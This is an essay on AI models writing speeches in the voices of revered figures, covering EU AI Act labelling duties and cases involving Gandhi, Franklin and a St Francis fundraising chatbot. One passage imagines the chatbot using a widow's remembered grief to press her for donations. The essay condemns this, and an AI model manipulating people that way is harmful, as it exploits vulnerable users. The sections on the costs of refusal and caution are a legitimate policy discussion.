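Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires disclosure but doesn't restrict what people use AI for, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A properly labelled video of Gandhi praising vaccines would therefore comply. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July, left their substance unchanged, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

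Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that companies providing generative AI must put a machine-readable mark on its output, while those who use it must label deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, a grace period that has ended. Correcting grammar doesn't trigger the marking duty, but William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* says that a paraphrase does if it changes the meaning, style or structure. If a model put Franklin's genuine passage into modern English, the result would probably need a mark. Chatbots must also tell people that they are talking to an AI system.

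When a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the Act still requires its maker to disclose it, but allows them to do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. According to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*, the maximum fine for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These rules would do little about a picture of Franklin with an invented line beneath it. If the charity uses a real portrait and only the words come from AI, the picture isn't a deepfake. The text needs no visible label if an employee reviewed it and the charity takes editorial responsibility. The machine-readable mark may not survive retyping, and parents can't see it even if it does.

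### Six requests

When somebody asks for a speech in the voice of a revered figure, the model can refuse, write the speech with a label, quote what the figure really said, make the case in its own voice, or combine these.

| Reply | What it does well | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Adds no false words to the record | Honest users get nothing, and forgers go elsewhere |
| Writing with a label | Keeps the drama and tells people who wrote it | The label may come off, and the figure may not have agreed |
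| Quoting real words | Gives people genuine testimony | The figure may have left little on the subject, or been wrong |
| Arguing in its own voice | Shows people whose argument it is | Loses the attention a famous name attracts |

If a teacher asks for a monologue in which Gandhi tells a class of fifteen-year-olds why he will not recommend vaccination, the model should write it. It should show him as stubborn and troubled as he was in 1930, without softening his medically wrong views. The monologue needs no disclaimers, since everyone in the room knows it is an exercise. After the monologue, the model should tell the teacher which statements come from *A Guide to Health* and from Desai's diary, which lines are invented, and which medical claims the class needs to correct.

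If the charity asks for a Franklin speech that it promises to label, the model should write that too. Even if the charity asked only for the speech, the reply should include an introduction for the presenter, such as "Benjamin Franklin never gave this speech. An AI system wrote it from what he published about smallpox." In the script, Franklin can talk about his son and regret, but a doctor should deliver the sentence on side effects. The reply should also include the genuine passage, because a charity that hasn't read it may prefer it.

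When the same charity asks for Gandhi, the model can help most by telling it that he opposed vaccination all his life. Many people who make this request won't know that, and most will probably choose someone else once they do. The model should then decline to write a campaign speech in which he recommends vaccines. It can instead offer to write a conversation in which he objects and a doctor answers, or to help a parent prepare a talk.

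The charity could fairly object that a labelled speech deceives nobody and that neither company's rules clearly forbid it. A model could also defensibly write the speech if it began with "Gandhi refused to recommend vaccination, and this imagines him changing his mind." But the charity wants the speech because a convert's testimony is powerful, and the model would have to make up that testimony. A model should write the same scene for a novelist, because readers of a novel aren't using Gandhi's opinion to decide whether to vaccinate their children.

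The quotation card is a simpler case. A volunteer wants Franklin's portrait with a short, inspiring line about vaccines in his style and no disclaimer. The model should refuse to put his name to an invented line, because the card is meant to make people believe he wrote it. It can offer a real quotation instead. Franklin warned parents who hesitated to inoculate their children that "the regret may be the same either way", which is short enough to fit on a card with the *Autobiography* cited underneath. The card should mention inoculation, so that nobody thinks he was writing about vaccines. If the volunteer prefers the invented line, the card can attribute it to the charity.

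Suppose a fundraising company wants a chatbot to play St Francis and ask his devotees for donations. Claude's constitution lets businesses give Claude a persona with its own name and personality, but not use it for deceptive tactics that could harm users. Anthropic also requires a chatbot that talks to the public to disclose that it is AI, at least at the start of each session. Even so, the chatbot could remember that a widow told it last month about her husband's death, and bring it up when she hesitates over a donation. A volunteer with a collecting tin and a friar's habit couldn't do that, which may be one reason few people mind him.

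The model could still play St Francis and talk about his life and poverty, using his surviving writings where it can. When the conversation turns to money, the charity should ask in its own name, out of character, and accept a refusal. The model should never suggest that the saint will be disappointed. If a lonely pensioner gave away her rent money because the saint seemed to want it, the company might be causing the kind of significant harm that Article 5 covers.

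In the last case, a father asks whether the measles vaccine is safe, and the model could reply that Franklin would tell him not to wait, though nobody asked for a revered figure's view. The father's question is sincere, so the answer is a sincere assertion and the limits on the model's own influence apply in full. Askell and Carlsmith also hold a model to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a user tells it to do. They compare a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted with one who does so on the client's instructions.

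The model should therefore answer the father in its own voice, with the evidence on safety. It may quote Franklin if the father says he is afraid of regretting his decision, because Franklin's experience bears on that fear and the words are real. It shouldn't invent an opinion for Franklin. It also shouldn't choose authorities to suit the listener, such as Franklin for a patriotic American or a saint for a Catholic, even if every quotation is genuine. It would then be choosing them for their influence over the listener, regardless of what they knew about vaccines.

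### The case against caution

A model that followed these suggestions too rigidly would serve satirists poorly. Franklin's last hoax, the speech by an Algerian official defending the enslavement of Christians, had no notice explaining the joke because readers were supposed to work it out. Anthropic exempts satire only when it is "clearly disclosed", so Franklin's hoax might not have qualified. OpenAI comes closer to how satire works when it reasons, in its example of the invented statistics, that a false statement isn't a lie to a user who has no reasonable expectation of truth. A satirist's audience may still need a moment to catch on, and a label in the first line would take that away.

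Playwrights and novelists have a similar complaint. Much historical fiction has real people saying things they never said, often things they would have hated. A writer may want to show Martin Luther King in old age, disappointed with his own movement. A model that kept interrupting to point out that King died at 39 wouldn't help the writer or inform anyone.

Refusals also give AI companies power over how people may imagine the past, and companies sometimes draw their rules too broadly. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed a general limit on political content to uses that deceive people or target voters. OpenAI counts it as a failure if a model refuses to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader. Askell and Carlsmith warn that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, because it can deprive people of information, creative work or education.

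Another objection is that, in practice, caution mostly inconveniences honest people. A forger can delete the introduction, or use one of the freely available models that nobody supervises. Labels could even help him, because if most AI-written speeches carry a notice, people may start to treat a speech without one as genuine.

These are strong arguments against refusing, but weaker ones against adding a note. The model can write the satire or the play without interruption and put any comment outside the text, where the writer can ignore it. Only campaigns need the disclosure inside the speech, because they want people to act on what the speech says. A note won't stop a determined forger, but the people who spread the Chief Seattle letter were mostly careless or trusting. People like that tend to post whatever they have, so if the model gives them a speech with an introduction, many will post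 both.
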